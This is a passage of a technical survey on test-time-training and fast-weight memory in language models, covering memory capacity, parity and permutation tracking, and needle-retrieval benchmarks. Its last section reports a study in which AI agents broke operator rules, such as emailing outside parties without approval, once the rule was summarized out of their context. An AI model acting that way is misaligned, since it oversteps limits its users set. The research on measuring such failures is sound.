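The formulas are accurate only for very large memories. Giorlandino and colleagues found that matrices of the sizes they trained stored more pairs than predicted, and they suggest from their theory that the error shrinks only as fast as $1/\ln p$, where $p$ is the number of pairs. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction of $-3p \ln\ln p$ to the $d^2$ required to store $p$ pairs. For $d = 128$, this would raise the maximum number of pairs from 1,160 to about 1,800.

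These results also give a capacity in bits. Picking one of $p$ values takes $\log_2 p$ bits, so $p$ pairs contain about $p \log_2 p$ bits. At the limit, the best matrix stores 0.72 bits per entry and the additive rule stores 0.18. The additive rule processes each pair only once, as a test-time-training layer does. At 0.18 bits each, 88 million weights would hold 16 million bits, still seven times the information in the random text of 128,000 tokens. The comparison is rough, because the fast weights of TTT-E2E are MLPs that train on a different loss, but it suggests that processing the input only once isn't enough to explain the lost facts.

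Trained models fall far short of these limits. In *ParaTTT*'s recall tests, the recurrent models used memories with $d = 128$, and the better ones could handle 32 pairs but not 64. The theory assumes that the keys are random and the memory receives a clean list of pairs. A trained layer has to identify which tokens form a pair and give them keys that it can find again.

The winner-take-all criterion is also stricter than good prediction requires. Barnfield and colleagues analyzed a looser criterion, in which the right value only has to rank within some top fraction of the values. For the top tenth, their formula allows about $0.25\,d^2$ pairs, or roughly 4,000 for $d = 128$. A memory that full would return the wrong value for some keys but still rank the right one fairly high. In a language model, moving the correct token from the middle of the ranking to near the top makes it more probable,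 which lowers the loss. An overfull memory would therefore be expected to improve prediction without exact recall, but so would a memory that never stored the fact and only picked up the style of the text.

### Similar keys

The theory's random keys point in nearly unrelated directions. In a contract, twenty drafts of the same price clause would produce keys that resemble one another, and overlapping keys interfere, as with the bolts and screws. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*, worked out how much of this interference a larger memory can remove. They studied an additive memory that first turns each key into $R$ random features. For $N$ stored pairs with random values, the cosine between the vector it returns for key $i$ and the correct value is approximately

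$$C_i \approx \Bigl(1 + \frac{N-1}{R} + \sum_{j \neq i} K_{ij}^2\Bigr)^{-1/2},$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between keys $i$ and $j$. A cosine of 1 means perfect recall.

The second term is noise from storing many pairs in a limited number of features, and it shrinks as the memory grows. The third depends only on the keys. With 100 pairs, 1,000 features and no similarity between keys, the cosine is 0.95, and with 10,000 features it is above 0.99. But if any two keys have a similarity of 0.1, the third term is 99 × 0.01 = 0.99, and the cosine can't exceed 0.71 at any memory size unless the keys are made less similar.

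The experiments behind this formula used images and medical scans, and the formula covers only additive writes. But large chunks make the delta rule behave additively, so the problem probably affects large-chunk layers too. It would also affect facts people are likely to ask about, such as which of several similar prices came first.

### Parity and swaps

Expressiveness tests, unlike capacity tests, need almost no storage, so failure must come from limits on what the model can compute. The easiest is parity, in which the model reads a sequence of zeros and ones and must report after each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd. A single bit of memory is enough, provided the model can flip it at every 1.

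Take a recurrence whose state is one number:

$$s_t = a_t\,s_{t-1} + b_t.$$

If $s$ starts at 1, the model can solve parity with $b_t = 0$ by setting $a_t$ to −1 when it reads a 1 and to 1 when it reads a 0. But a forget gate like the one in Mamba2 lies between 0 and 1, so it can shrink the state but never change its sign. The model could count the ones instead, but the count keeps growing, and at limited precision it eventually becomes too coarse to distinguish odd from even.

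The delta rule has the same problem in its usual form. Each write multiplies the content stored under a key of length 1 by $1 - \eta$ before adding the new value. Designers normally keep $\eta$ between 0 and 1, so this factor isn't negative either. Allowing $\eta$ up to 2 lets the factor go as low as −1. Suppose the memory returns 3 for bolts and the layer writes the value 0 with $\eta = 2$. The memory then returns 3 + 2 × (0 − 3) = −3. This doesn't help the memory learn that bolts cost 0, because the error is as large as before, but it does flip the sign of the stored value.

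Grazzi and colleagues showed in 2025 that DeltaNet with fixed precision can't recognize parity if $\eta$ stays below 1 but can if $\eta$ ranges up to 2, according to *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The larger range allows negative eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which an update stretches the state along a particular direction.

Tracking swaps is harder than tracking parity because the order of the swaps matters. In the standard test, the model reads a sequence of rearrangements of $n$ items and must give the overall rearrangement after each one. Researchers call the set of all rearrangements of $n$ items $S_n$. Five items have 120 possible arrangements, so each answer takes less than 7 bits to store. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes that a linear recurrence can track rearrangements of $n$ items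 with a state of only $n - 1$ numbers.

A diagonal recurrence, such as Mamba's, multiplies each entry of its state by a separate factor and never mixes entries. The order of these multiplications doesn't matter, since multiplying by 0.5 and then 0.9 has the same effect as multiplying by 0.9 and then 0.5. The order of swaps does matter. If three clauses stand in the order A, B, C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A, but swapping the last two first gives C, A, B. *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Selective State-Space Models* (2024) shows that, in a broad class of models with diagonal updates, the part of the state that comes from the starting state carries no information about the order of the inputs.

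The delta rule can mix entries, and with $\eta = 2$ it can swap them. Let the state be two numbers $(a, b)$ and use the key $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ with a value of 0. The update multiplies the state by

$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns $(a, b)$ into $(b, a)$. One delta step therefore performs one swap. Rearranging $n$ items can take up to $n - 1$ swaps, so a layer that has to do this at a single token may need several steps there. This is the idea behind DeltaProduct, a linear model that applies several delta steps per token. Multiplying their matrices gives it rearrangements that no single step can produce.

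### What the proofs cover

Computer scientists compare the difficulty of such problems by how deep a circuit must be to solve them. Depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another, even with unlimited parallel hardware. Parity is in the class TC⁰, whose circuits have constant depth and can use gates that take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Tracking rearrangements of five items is among the hardest problems in NC¹, where depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. According to *M²RNN* (2026), following a chess game or evaluating a program is at least as hard.

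Transformers and diagonal linear recurrences both lie within TC⁰. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but most researchers think it is. If so, no such model of fixed depth can track five items through arbitrarily long sequences, regardless of its size or training. Merrill and colleagues extended the comparison to other recurrent models:

| Type of model | A representative hard problem it can solve | Depth for 64,000 to 1 million tokens |
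|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Mamba | Parity, among other TC⁰ problems | At most about 16 to 20 |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | Multiplying a long sequence of matrices | About three times as much |
| Nonlinear recurrence | Deciding whether two points in a graph are connected | Probably about 256 to 400 |

The depths are proportional to these numbers, and in the last row precision is assumed to grow only with the logarithm of the length. RWKV-7, another recurrent model, has an update similar to DeltaNet's. Both models gain a lot of expressiveness with little extra depth. A nonlinear recurrence can be even more expressive, but its nonlinearity also makes it hard to run in parallel.

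Small trained models behaved as the theory predicts. Only nonlinear recurrent networks did well on a graph-connectivity task. On matrix multiplication, nonlinear recurrent networks and DeltaNet-style models succeeded, while Transformers and Mamba failed.

Being in TC⁰ doesn't guarantee that a model's update can express parity, let alone that the model will learn it. Mamba can't compute parity at fixed precision because its factors are positive, even though parity is in TC⁰. The proofs about DeltaNet also let numerical precision grow with the length of the text, which real hardware doesn't allow.

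Adding layers can partly compensate. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) recounts proofs that a Transformer can handle these tasks if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) notes that diagonal linear networks also need more layers as sequences get longer, and that in practice they fail to learn even an approximate solution when the number of layers is bounded. In its experiments, letting larger groups of entries mix consistently improved the tracking of rearrangements, but letting each update draw on more of the previous states didn't.

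A model can also write out each intermediate arrangement as text, and the limit on Transformers doesn't apply when it does. In the negotiation, it could list the clauses in their current order after every swap. This works only if the model has some indication, while reading, that it will be asked about the order.

### What could gradient updates add?

A test-time-training layer whose memory is a matrix updated after every token follows the delta rule, so it has the expressiveness of a linear model. If the memory is an MLP instead, its gradient depends nonlinearly on the current weights, so one token can change how the next one affects the memory. This makes the layer a nonlinear recurrence, the most expressive type in the table.

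It is unclear whether a test-time-training layer has the full expressive power of nonlinear recurrences. Merrill and colleagues' proofs of what nonlinear recurrences can do use networks whose update is a general function with freely chosen weights. However, a test-time-training layer can change its memory only by steps that reduce its inner loss. There seems to be no published proof that such steps are enough to solve the harder problems.

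Chunking can take the advantage away. Sun and colleagues point out that earlier tokens reach the current weights by two routes. Their updates are part of the running total, and they also alter the weights at which the layer computes later gradients. If the layer computes all of a chunk's gradients at the chunk's starting weights, $W_{\text{start}}$, only the first route remains open within the chunk:

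$$W_t = W_{\text{start}} - \eta \sum_{s \le t} \nabla \ell(W_{\text{start}}; x_s).$$

In the parity task, every 1 in a chunk produces the same gradient $g$, assuming that earlier layers haven't made the ones look different from each other. After $m$ ones, the weights have moved by $-\eta m g$. This counts the ones instead of flipping a bit, so a later part of the network must work out whether the count is odd. If the weights were updated after every token, the gradient for the second 1 would be computed with weights that the first had already changed, so it could undo the first one's effect. With chunked updates, this can happen only between chunks. In a text of 4,096 tokens, TTT-MLP computes gradients with 256 successive sets of weights, while LaCT with chunks of 2,048 tokens uses only two.

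The per-token momentum and decay factors in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* make the update depend on token order again, but they don't restore the ability to flip or swap stored content, which chunking removes. The factors always lie between 0 and 1, so within a chunk the update can only fade old content and add new content.

### Testing nonlinear updates directly

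*ParaTTT* approximates the token-by-token updates of an MLP memory in rounds that each process the whole text in parallel. The method starts with an initial estimate of zero for the gradients that reach the memory's hidden layer at every token. It uses these gradients to compute the weights the memory would have had at each token, recomputes all the gradients at those weights, and repeats. The exact sequence of gradients is a fixed point, so another round would leave it unchanged. An undamped version would be exact with as many rounds as tokens, but the models normally use two. When they generate text, they use the exact update at every token.

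At 4,096 tokens, two rounds came as close to the exact result as TTT-MLP's method did with blocks of about five tokens, and took 1/32 of the time. These figures come from a memory with random weights. The gap to the exact updates is larger in trained models on long documents, and extra rounds close only part of it.

The researchers trained small two-layer models from scratch on parity and on $S_3$, the rearrangements of three items. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs:

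| | Parity, 256 tokens | $S_3$, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 17 |
| Attention | 55.6 | 40.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 63.3 | 47.4 |
| ParaTTT, 1 round | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| ParaTTT, 2 rounds | 97.6 | 81.0 |
| ParaTTT, 5 rounds | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| ParaTTT, 8 rounds | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The increase from one round to five fits the idea that stale gradients reduce expressiveness. Each model trained with its own number of rounds, and the models differ mainly in how closely their gradients follow the token-by-token updates. With a quarter of the training steps, the scores on $S_3$ were much less consistent, and three runs with ten rounds ranged from 43% to nearly 100%. None of the models solved a longer version of the $S_3$ task.

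TTT-MLP, which updates in blocks of 16 tokens, fell between the two groups on parity. It scored 87% at 128 tokens and 58% at 1,024, where ParaTTT still scored 78% to 80%. The researchers caution that these results don't establish that block gradients cause the gap. The two models also differ in other ways, including memory size.

The tests also don't show that state tracking requires a nonlinear memory. The paper acknowledges that a linear model with negative eigenvalues can solve parity, but Gated DeltaNet in its usual form has no negative eigenvalues. A fairer comparison would use a delta-rule model with $\eta$ up to 2, or one with several delta steps per token. In 2024, *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* reported that a one-layer linear model learned to compose permutations when its whole transition matrix could depend on the input.

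More faithful updates had mixed effects on ordinary language. Training the 340-million-parameter ParaTTT model with five rounds instead of two raised its scores on all four tests that ask for facts from a document, including from 41.9% to 45.0% on the web pages. But its perplexity worsened from 26.93 to 28.44 on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. A gain on parity therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better language model.

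Another synthetic task combines storage with computation. The model reads a text containing pointers from one position to an earlier one, and must follow a given number of them to find a token. ParaTTT and Gated DeltaNet succeeded at every number of pointers tested, while Mamba2 failed when it had to follow four. The two-layer attention model had access to all the pointers but couldn't follow them in sequence because it had too few layers.

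The ranking reversed on plain recall. When the researchers increased the number of key-value pairs to 64 and doubled the width of the models, only the attention model solved the task, and ParaTTT failed. Yet the attention model did little better than guessing on parity, which needs one bit of memory, while ParaTTT with five rounds got every answer right across 256 tokens.

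## Can the updated weights return one specific fact from far back?

Unlike a list of random key-value pairs, most documents contain details that aren't worth remembering. For example, a supplier's first price might take up five tokens out of 100,000, with nothing to mark it as what the buyer will ask about. Needle tests imitate this by hiding a short string in a long text.

Most of the results here come from three tasks in RULER, each with a single needle. In the pass-key task, the needle is a number, and the surrounding text is a few short sentences repeated many times. The number task hides a similar number in ordinary prose. The UUID task also uses prose, but its needle is an identifier of 32 random hexadecimal digits, so the model has to copy a long string exactly. All three needles stand out because they are unrelated to the surrounding text.

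BABILong, another benchmark, is harder because the model must combine facts scattered through a very long document. One sentence might say that Mary is in the kitchen, and another, 50,000 tokens later, that she picked up the milk. The model needs both sentences to work out where the milk is.

### TTT-E2E finds what is still in its window

Tandon and colleagues ran the three RULER tasks on their 3-billion-parameter models after fine-tuning them on texts of 128,000 tokens. These are the pass-key scores, with a last row added for comparison:

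| Tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Full attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Sliding window, no updates | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Share of the text inside an 8K window | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

TTT-E2E and the sliding-window model can both attend to the last 8,000 tokens. If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, a model that finds every needle inside the window and none outside it would score the share in the last row. Both models come within a few points of that share, so the updated weights seem to have returned almost no needles from outside the window. This is an inference from the table, and Tandon and colleagues don't make the comparison.

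To see how little room there is for another explanation, let $s$ be the share of the text inside the window and $r$ the fraction of the remaining needles that the weights return. The expected score is

$$s + (1 - s)\,r.$$

If the weights had returned just one in ten of the needles outside the window, the score at 128,000 tokens would have been about 0.16 instead of 0.06. Sampling noise could still obscure a small value of $r$.

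The number task strengthens the inference. TTT-E2E scored 0.43 at 16,000 tokens, 0.16 at 64,000 and 0.05 at 128,000, slightly off the expected shares. But the sliding-window model, Mamba 2, Gated DeltaNet and the key-value-binding model got exactly the same three scores. The simplest explanation is that all five models were tested on the same texts and answered correctly only when the needle fell in the last 8,000 tokens. Four of them have some form of memory beyond the window, but it made no difference to their scores.

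On the UUID task, models made mistakes even at 8,000 tokens, where the attention window covers the whole context. Full attention scored 0.64, TTT-E2E 0.77 and Gated DeltaNet 0.91, so the extra memory may help with copying a long string that attention can still reach. It didn't help with retrieval from farther back, since TTT-E2E and Gated DeltaNet both fell to 0.03 at 128,000 tokens, while full attention still scored 0.64.

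Tandon and colleagues attribute the failure to compression, which leaves out "seemingly irrelevant details, such as the target string". That makes sense because the outer loop trains the model to make updates that lower the loss on later text, and a random number in a book almost never comes up again. Training therefore doesn't penalise the model for forgetting the number, even if its fast weights have plenty of room for it.

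### Two methods that do better

Updating weights doesn't have to fail this way. Behrouz and colleagues trained Titans models of up to 760 million parameters on texts of 4,000 tokens and ran needle tests on texts up to four times as long. These are the percentages correct at 16,000 tokens:

| | Pass-key | Number | Third needle type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans, memory as context | 98.4 | 97.4 | 95.2 |
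| Titans, memory module alone | 96.2 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| Sun and colleagues' TTT | 88.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 71.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Mamba2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(The paper labels the third type "W", presumably for "word".) The second row is the most informative because the memory module on its own has no attention, so an attention window can't explain its scores. Behrouz and colleagues credit its lead over the older TTT layer to momentum and forgetting, and its lead over Mamba2 to a deeper memory that can also remove what it has stored.

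A small Titans model fine-tuned on BABILong outscored GPT-4, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B on that benchmark. It also beat a system that retrieves relevant passages for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about 70 times as many parameters. These results are weaker evidence about memory than they may seem, because Titans had trained on the benchmark's tasks and the paper doesn't describe the large models as fine-tuned. In a fairer comparison, Titans beat two small models that were also fine-tuned, Mamba and RMT. RMT is a Transformer that compresses earlier text into 16 memory vectors. In a separate comparison without fine-tuning, Titans also beat GPT-4 and several open models of up to 9 billion parameters.

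Other groups have rebuilt Titans, but their tests don't check these scores. Di Nepi and colleagues' version read at most 512 tokens. E²-TTT couldn't find an official implementation either, and used its own version to measure speed and memory use.

E²-TTT itself is the second positive case. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* reports needle tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter version that trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens. Its attention window covers only 512 tokens, so the window share shrinks quickly:

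| Tokens | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-key (%) | 95.6 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 93.6 |
| Number (%) | 96.8 | 87.6 | 40.6 | 6.0 |
| Share of the text inside the window (%) | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 3.1 |

The same architecture without fast weights scored 26.8% on pass-keys at 2,000 tokens, 6.8% at 8,000 and 2.8% at 16,000, again close to the share of the text that fits in the attention window. So the fast weights must be supplying nearly all the distant pass-keys. But without the attention branch, the model scored zero at every length tested, because its fast weights carry no information from one token to another within the same chunk.

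The abstract reports accuracy above 90% at eight times the training length. This is true for pass-keys, but accuracy on the number task had fallen to 6% at that length.

### Why do the results differ so much?

The E²-TTT paper also reports results for its own 1.3-billion-parameter version of TTT-E2E, trained on the same data as the E²-TTT model. This version's pass-key scores were 27.6% at 2,000 tokens, 12.6% at 4,000, 6.4% at 8,000 and 3.0% at 16,000. A second group therefore found the window-share pattern, with a much smaller window. The group was testing a competitor's method on a small training budget, but its version scored 100% at 512 tokens, so it could do the task at that length.

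Both groups also tested LaCT, which allows a comparison. In each row below, the text is four times as long as the window, so a model that finds only what is in the window should score about 25%.

| Pass-key accuracy (%) | LaCT (key-value binding) | TTT-E2E (next-token loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Tandon and colleagues: 8K window, 32K text | 22 | 24 |
| E²-TTT researchers: 512-token window, 2K text | 100 | 27.6 |

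LaCT retrieved every needle in one setup and apparently none outside the attention window in the other. Training probably explains much of the difference. Tandon and colleagues pretrained on 8,000-token texts with an 8,000-token window, so attention could reach the whole text and the model didn't need to recall anything through its fast weights. They trained it on longer texts only during fine-tuning, which used 5% as many tokens as pretraining. In the setup where LaCT retrieved every needle, the window was 512 tokens, so most of a 2,000-token text was out of reach of the later tokens throughout training.

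Distance also matters, because each update can damage what the memory already holds. LaCT makes about four updates over a text of 2,000 tokens at a chunk size of 512, and 32 updates over 32,000 tokens at a chunk size of 1,000. In the small-window setup, LaCT's score fell to 81.0% at 4,000 tokens, 37.4% at 8,000 and 3.0% at 16,000.

However, the window can't fully explain the result, because TTT-E2E stayed near the window share even with the small window. The most likely other cause is the write objective. Key-value binding trains the layer to store every token's value, whether or not the token matters later, and provides a query to look that value up. TTT-E2E has no such lookup, and a pass-key barely affects the average loss of its chunk.

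A layer can also learn to write some tokens more strongly than others, and in E²-TTT's tests, recall depended almost entirely on which tokens those were. E²-TTT shuffled the learning rates, which set how strongly each token is written, among the tokens of each text after training. Pass-key accuracy at 16,000 tokens dropped from 93.6% to 6.0%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text barely rose, from 19.94 to 20.39. Shuffling the momentum factors instead left accuracy at 86.2%.

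This also suggests why pass-keys are so much easier to recall than numbers in prose. The filler around a pass-key repeats the same few sentences, so the pass-key is the only new thing to store, and the layer can learn to write little for the rest. Ordinary prose keeps introducing new names, dates and claims, any of which might matter. A price from a contract negotiation is harder still to recall, because it competes with dozens of other prices.

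Results on real documents are correspondingly modest. On three tests of extracting facts from documents of up to 2,000 tokens, E²-TTT averaged 43.6%, compared with 36.7% for LaCT and 53.3% for a Transformer with full attention. The fast weights raised the average LongBench score from 11.2 to 14.1, whereas they had raised pass-key accuracy at 16,000 tokens from 2.8% to 93.6%. A pass-key score therefore poorly predicts how well a model finds facts in real text.

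### Giving each fact its own place

One way to handle competing facts is to store them in different places. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) replaces the small matrix or MLP inside the layer with a table of 262,144 slots, and each token uses only eight of them.

Comparing a query with 262,144 keys would be far too slow, so the layer treats the slots as a grid of 512 rows and 512 columns. It splits the query in two, uses one half to pick the eight best-matching rows and the other to pick the eight best-matching columns, and then chooses the best eight of the 64 slots where they cross. That takes 1,024 comparisons plus a little sorting. The output is a weighted average of the values in those eight slots.

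To write, the layer takes a gradient step on the squared error between this average and a target value, which comes from the next token. The step changes only the slots the layer used. In the bolts-and-screws example, the two prices would ideally go into separate slots, so storing one would not change the other. A second loss spreads the writes across the table, because otherwise the layer tends to use only a small fraction of it.

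Zhao and Jones added three of these layers to language models with about 112 million parameters. This raised the total to roughly 520 million, although each token uses only about 116 million. They trained the models on texts of 4,000 tokens, then hid five needles in each test text, each with a four-character ID and a six-digit number. The question gives one ID, so the other four needles are decoys. This test is closer than a RULER needle to asking for the first of several prices.

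After a single reading, accuracy was often below 10%. Zhao and Jones also let the model reread the text, updating its memory after each pass. A second reading often raised accuracy above 50%, and further readings raised it above 70%. The memory still worked on texts of 128,000 tokens, 32 times the training length.

The information was evidently available, but one pass wasn't enough to store it well. Rereading requires keeping the original text, though, and four passes over 128,000 tokens mean processing 512,000. The method is also slow for now. A model with three of these layers trained at about a third of the speed of the same model without them, which Zhao and Jones attribute to unoptimized code.

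They also looked inside the table while one model answered a question about a 4,000-token text it had read four times. For each of the six digits, the model read eight slots in each of two layers, and most of these contained the correct next digit from the right needle. Some slots held digits from the decoys or unrelated words, but the correct ones outweighed them. This is a single example, but the memory in it works as the storage account of these layers would predict.

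### Using the question to decide what to write

In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) build on In-Place TTT, which adds every chunk to the fast weights at the same strength. They tested In-Place TTT on LongMemEval-S, which has 500 questions about chat histories of about 115,000 tokens each. The updates raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only from 33.4% to 33.6%.

The benchmark records which sessions contain each answer, so Wu and colleagues could vary the strength of relevant and irrelevant writes separately. Strengthening the writes for chunks that contain the answer raised accuracy from 33.6% to 37.8%, while strengthening those for irrelevant chunks lowered it from 34.8% to 29.6%. This is direct evidence that irrelevant writes reduce accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show whether they overwrite the answer or disrupt the model in some other way.

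A deployed model doesn't know where the answer is, so Select-TTT estimates it from the question. For each position in a chunk, it passes the model's internal state through the output layer and measures how probable that makes the words of the question. It averages the best tenth of the positions to get a score for the chunk and turns the scores into multipliers $\lambda_i$ for the update:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,\lambda_i\,\hat{V}_i^\top Z_i.$$

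The multipliers are capped at 10 and average about 1, so the total amount of writing stays roughly the same. Accuracy rose to 37.4% with Llama. With Qwen3-4B it was 28.8%, compared with 25.4% for uniform writes and 27.2% for no updates. On LoCoMo, another set of questions about long conversations, the gains over uniform writes were 1.5 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen.

These gains are small. With Llama, the gain is 19 more correct answers out of 500, mostly on questions that combine several sessions or depend on dates. On questions about something the user had said in a single session, which are closest to a needle test, accuracy fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Qwen improved on those questions but got worse on questions about something the assistant had said.

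The relevance score is also imprecise. Its top-ranked chunk contained the answer only 20% of the time, and at least one of its top five chunks did 58% of the time. The score still beat two standard relevance measures, but it missed the answer often enough that better storage of the answer probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

Ordinary training on similar questions helped more than selectively updating the weights during inference. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B further on question-answering data with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, which raised its accuracy on LongMemEval-S from 27.2% to 35.0% without any updates during inference. Adding uniform updates brought accuracy to 35.6%, while selective updates brought it to 37.4%.

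Select-TTT also needs the question before it updates the weights, whereas the model in the negotiation would have to store the supplier's price long before anyone asked about it. As with In-Place TTT, the models keep full attention, so these scores don't show that the fast weights are storing the answer.

### Writing where the text changes

Double-Take, from Raghavan and colleagues, selects what to write without using a question. It is an 87-million-parameter model of DNA with only local attention. At each position, it averages its representations of the 512 positions on the left, does the same on the right, and writes the difference. This difference is close to zero where the two sides are similar and large where one kind of sequence changes to another.

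In a synthetic test, the model had to recall pairs whose key and value sat at different positions. Once the full memory had stored a pair, distance alone did little to reduce recall, which fell from 0.859 to 0.827 when the pairs were moved from near to far. When sliding-window attention replaced the memory, the same move reduced recall from 0.142 to 0.019.

Raghavan and colleagues tested whether the model could recognize the boundaries between the regions a chromosome folds into, using real DNA. They trained it on sequences of 32,000 bases, and its score (an AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.927 at 131,000 bases and 0.856 at about 1 million. Recognizing boundaries suits a memory that stores changes, but it doesn't test recall.

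It's unclear how much of this would help with text. A price that takes up five tokens shifts a 512-token average by only about 1%, so a change of subject would affect the update much more than a single fact would. The update also depends on what comes next in the sequence, which isn't available when a model is generating text.

The tests of these methods differ so much that their scores can't be ranked against each other:

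| | Parameters | Training length | What the model had to return | Full attention? | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E | 3 billion | 8K, then 128K | Pass-key, number, UUID | No | Its developers; E²-TTT's developers, with a 1.3-billion-parameter version |
| Titans | Up to 760 million | 4K | Pass-key, number, "W"; combined facts | No | Its developers |
| E²-TTT | 1.3 billion | 2K | Pass-key, number | No | Its developers |
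| Fast-weight Product Key Memory | About 520 million, 116 million active | 4K | One of five numbers | In some versions | Its developers |
| Select-TTT | 4 and 8 billion | Up to 128K in further training | Answers about chat histories | Yes | Its developers |
| Double-Take | 87 million | 32,000 DNA bases | Synthetic pairs | No | Its developers |

### Keeping a few layers of full attention

Developers who need exact recall can also keep full attention in some layers and use something cheaper in the rest. Tandon and colleagues included a model of this kind, with one full-attention layer after every five sliding-window layers and no weight updates:

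| Tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-key | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Number | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| UUID | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Up to 64,000 tokens, it returned far more pass-keys and numbers than any of Tandon and colleagues' models without full attention. At 128,000 tokens it lost most of that advantage, and they don't say why. Length alone can't be the reason, since a model with full attention in every layer still scored 0.99, 0.86 and 0.64 on the three tasks after similar training. It had trouble with long strings at much shorter contexts, and by 64,000 tokens its UUID score was barely above the window share of 0.125.

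A hybrid's cache still grows with the text, but more slowly. Under Lee and colleagues' assumptions, keeping full attention in a sixth of the layers would take roughly 9 GB at 128,000 tokens, including the windows. That is far less than the 40 GB for full attention in every layer, but more than twice what TTT-E2E needs.

A model that combines full attention with fast weights may not use the fast weights. Each of Zhao and Jones's memory layers has a gate that controls how much of the memory's output to use. In models that also had full attention, the gates stayed near zero. When Zhao and Jones limited attention to 512 tokens with 90% probability during training, the models relied on the memory more. The models with the most open gates also gained the most from rereading. These results support the explanation of LaCT's failure in Tandon and colleagues' tests, where attention covered the whole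 text throughout pretraining.

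## Can they keep an instruction or promise in force over a long interaction?

In a needle test, the model gets a question that points to the fact it needs, but it has to follow an instruction without that help. Suppose that, 500 tokens into the contract negotiation, the buyer tells the model never to email the supplier before legal approves. Nobody repeats the rule over the next 100,000 tokens, but the model has to apply it every time it might email the supplier.

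To do so, the model has to store the rule, recognize when it applies, act on it even under pressure, and drop it when the buyer withdraws it. The negotiation might test these four abilities as follows:

| Token | What happens | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | The buyer states the rule | Store it |
| 30,000 | The buyer asks the model to send Marta the new delivery schedule | Recognize that the rule applies |
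| 60,000 | The supplier's offer expires at midnight, and nobody in legal is answering | Hold the email back anyway |
| 80,000 | Legal approves draft four | Send draft four, but not draft five |
| 95,000 | The buyer says that legal no longer needs to see emails | Drop the rule |

The request at token 30,000 mentions neither the supplier nor legal. Marta is the supplier's sales director, and her name first came up 20,000 tokens earlier, so the model has to connect her to the rule without help. At token 95,000, the model has to consider who is speaking, because the same sentence from the supplier should change nothing. A test also has to count needless refusals, because a model that never sent any email would never break the rule.

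Keeping a promise requires the same things of the model as following an instruction, except that the model wrote the promise. If the model tells the supplier that no order will go out before a site visit, it must still keep to that when the buyer later asks it to place an order.

There seems to be no published test of whether a model that updates its weights while reading can keep an instruction or promise in force over a long interaction. Tandon and colleagues tested TTT-E2E only as a base model, and Feng and colleagues tested In-Place TTT on prediction, common-sense questions and RULER. Loss and needle-in-a-haystack scores don't measure this ability, so the direct evidence comes from models with fixed weights.

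### When the rule drops out of the text

Agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, often build up more text than they can keep. The software around them then replaces older messages with a short summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested what this does to rules. In each of nine tasks, an agent received a rule, did some ordinary work, and then got a request that would break the rule, such as emailing someone outside the company. Code checked what the agent did. These are the violation rates across seven models:

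| Condition | Violations (%) |
|---|---|
| No rule | 47 |
| Rule in the full text | 0 |
| Rule stated, then history summarized | 30 |
| The same, with the rule put back after the summary | 0 |

Agents complied about half the time without ever seeing the rule, so compliance alone is poor evidence of memory. A fairer measure is

$$R = \frac{v_{\text{none}} - v_{\text{early}}}{v_{\text{none}} - v_{\text{restated}}},$$

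where $v$ is the violation rate with no rule, with a rule stated only early on, and with a rule restated at the end. $R$ is 1 if the early statement works as well as restating the rule and 0 if the buyer might as well have said nothing. Chen's figures give (47 − 30)/(47 − 0), or 0.36. For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, $R$ is negative, because it broke the rule more often after a summary (59%) than when it had never received one (37%). Chen suggests that the summary kept the pending task and dropped the rule. With 27 runs per condition, though, that is 16 violations against 10, which could be partly chance.

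In a further test, the model GLM-5.1 violated the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was added back to the same summary. The missing rule therefore caused the failures.

Summarizing increased violations most for company-specific rules, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. Models often refuse to break those norms anyway because of their training. The buyer's rule is like the company-specific rules, since nothing in ordinary training would stop a model from emailing a supplier, so if the fast weights lose the rule, the slow weights won't make the model follow it.

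### When the rule is there but has no effect

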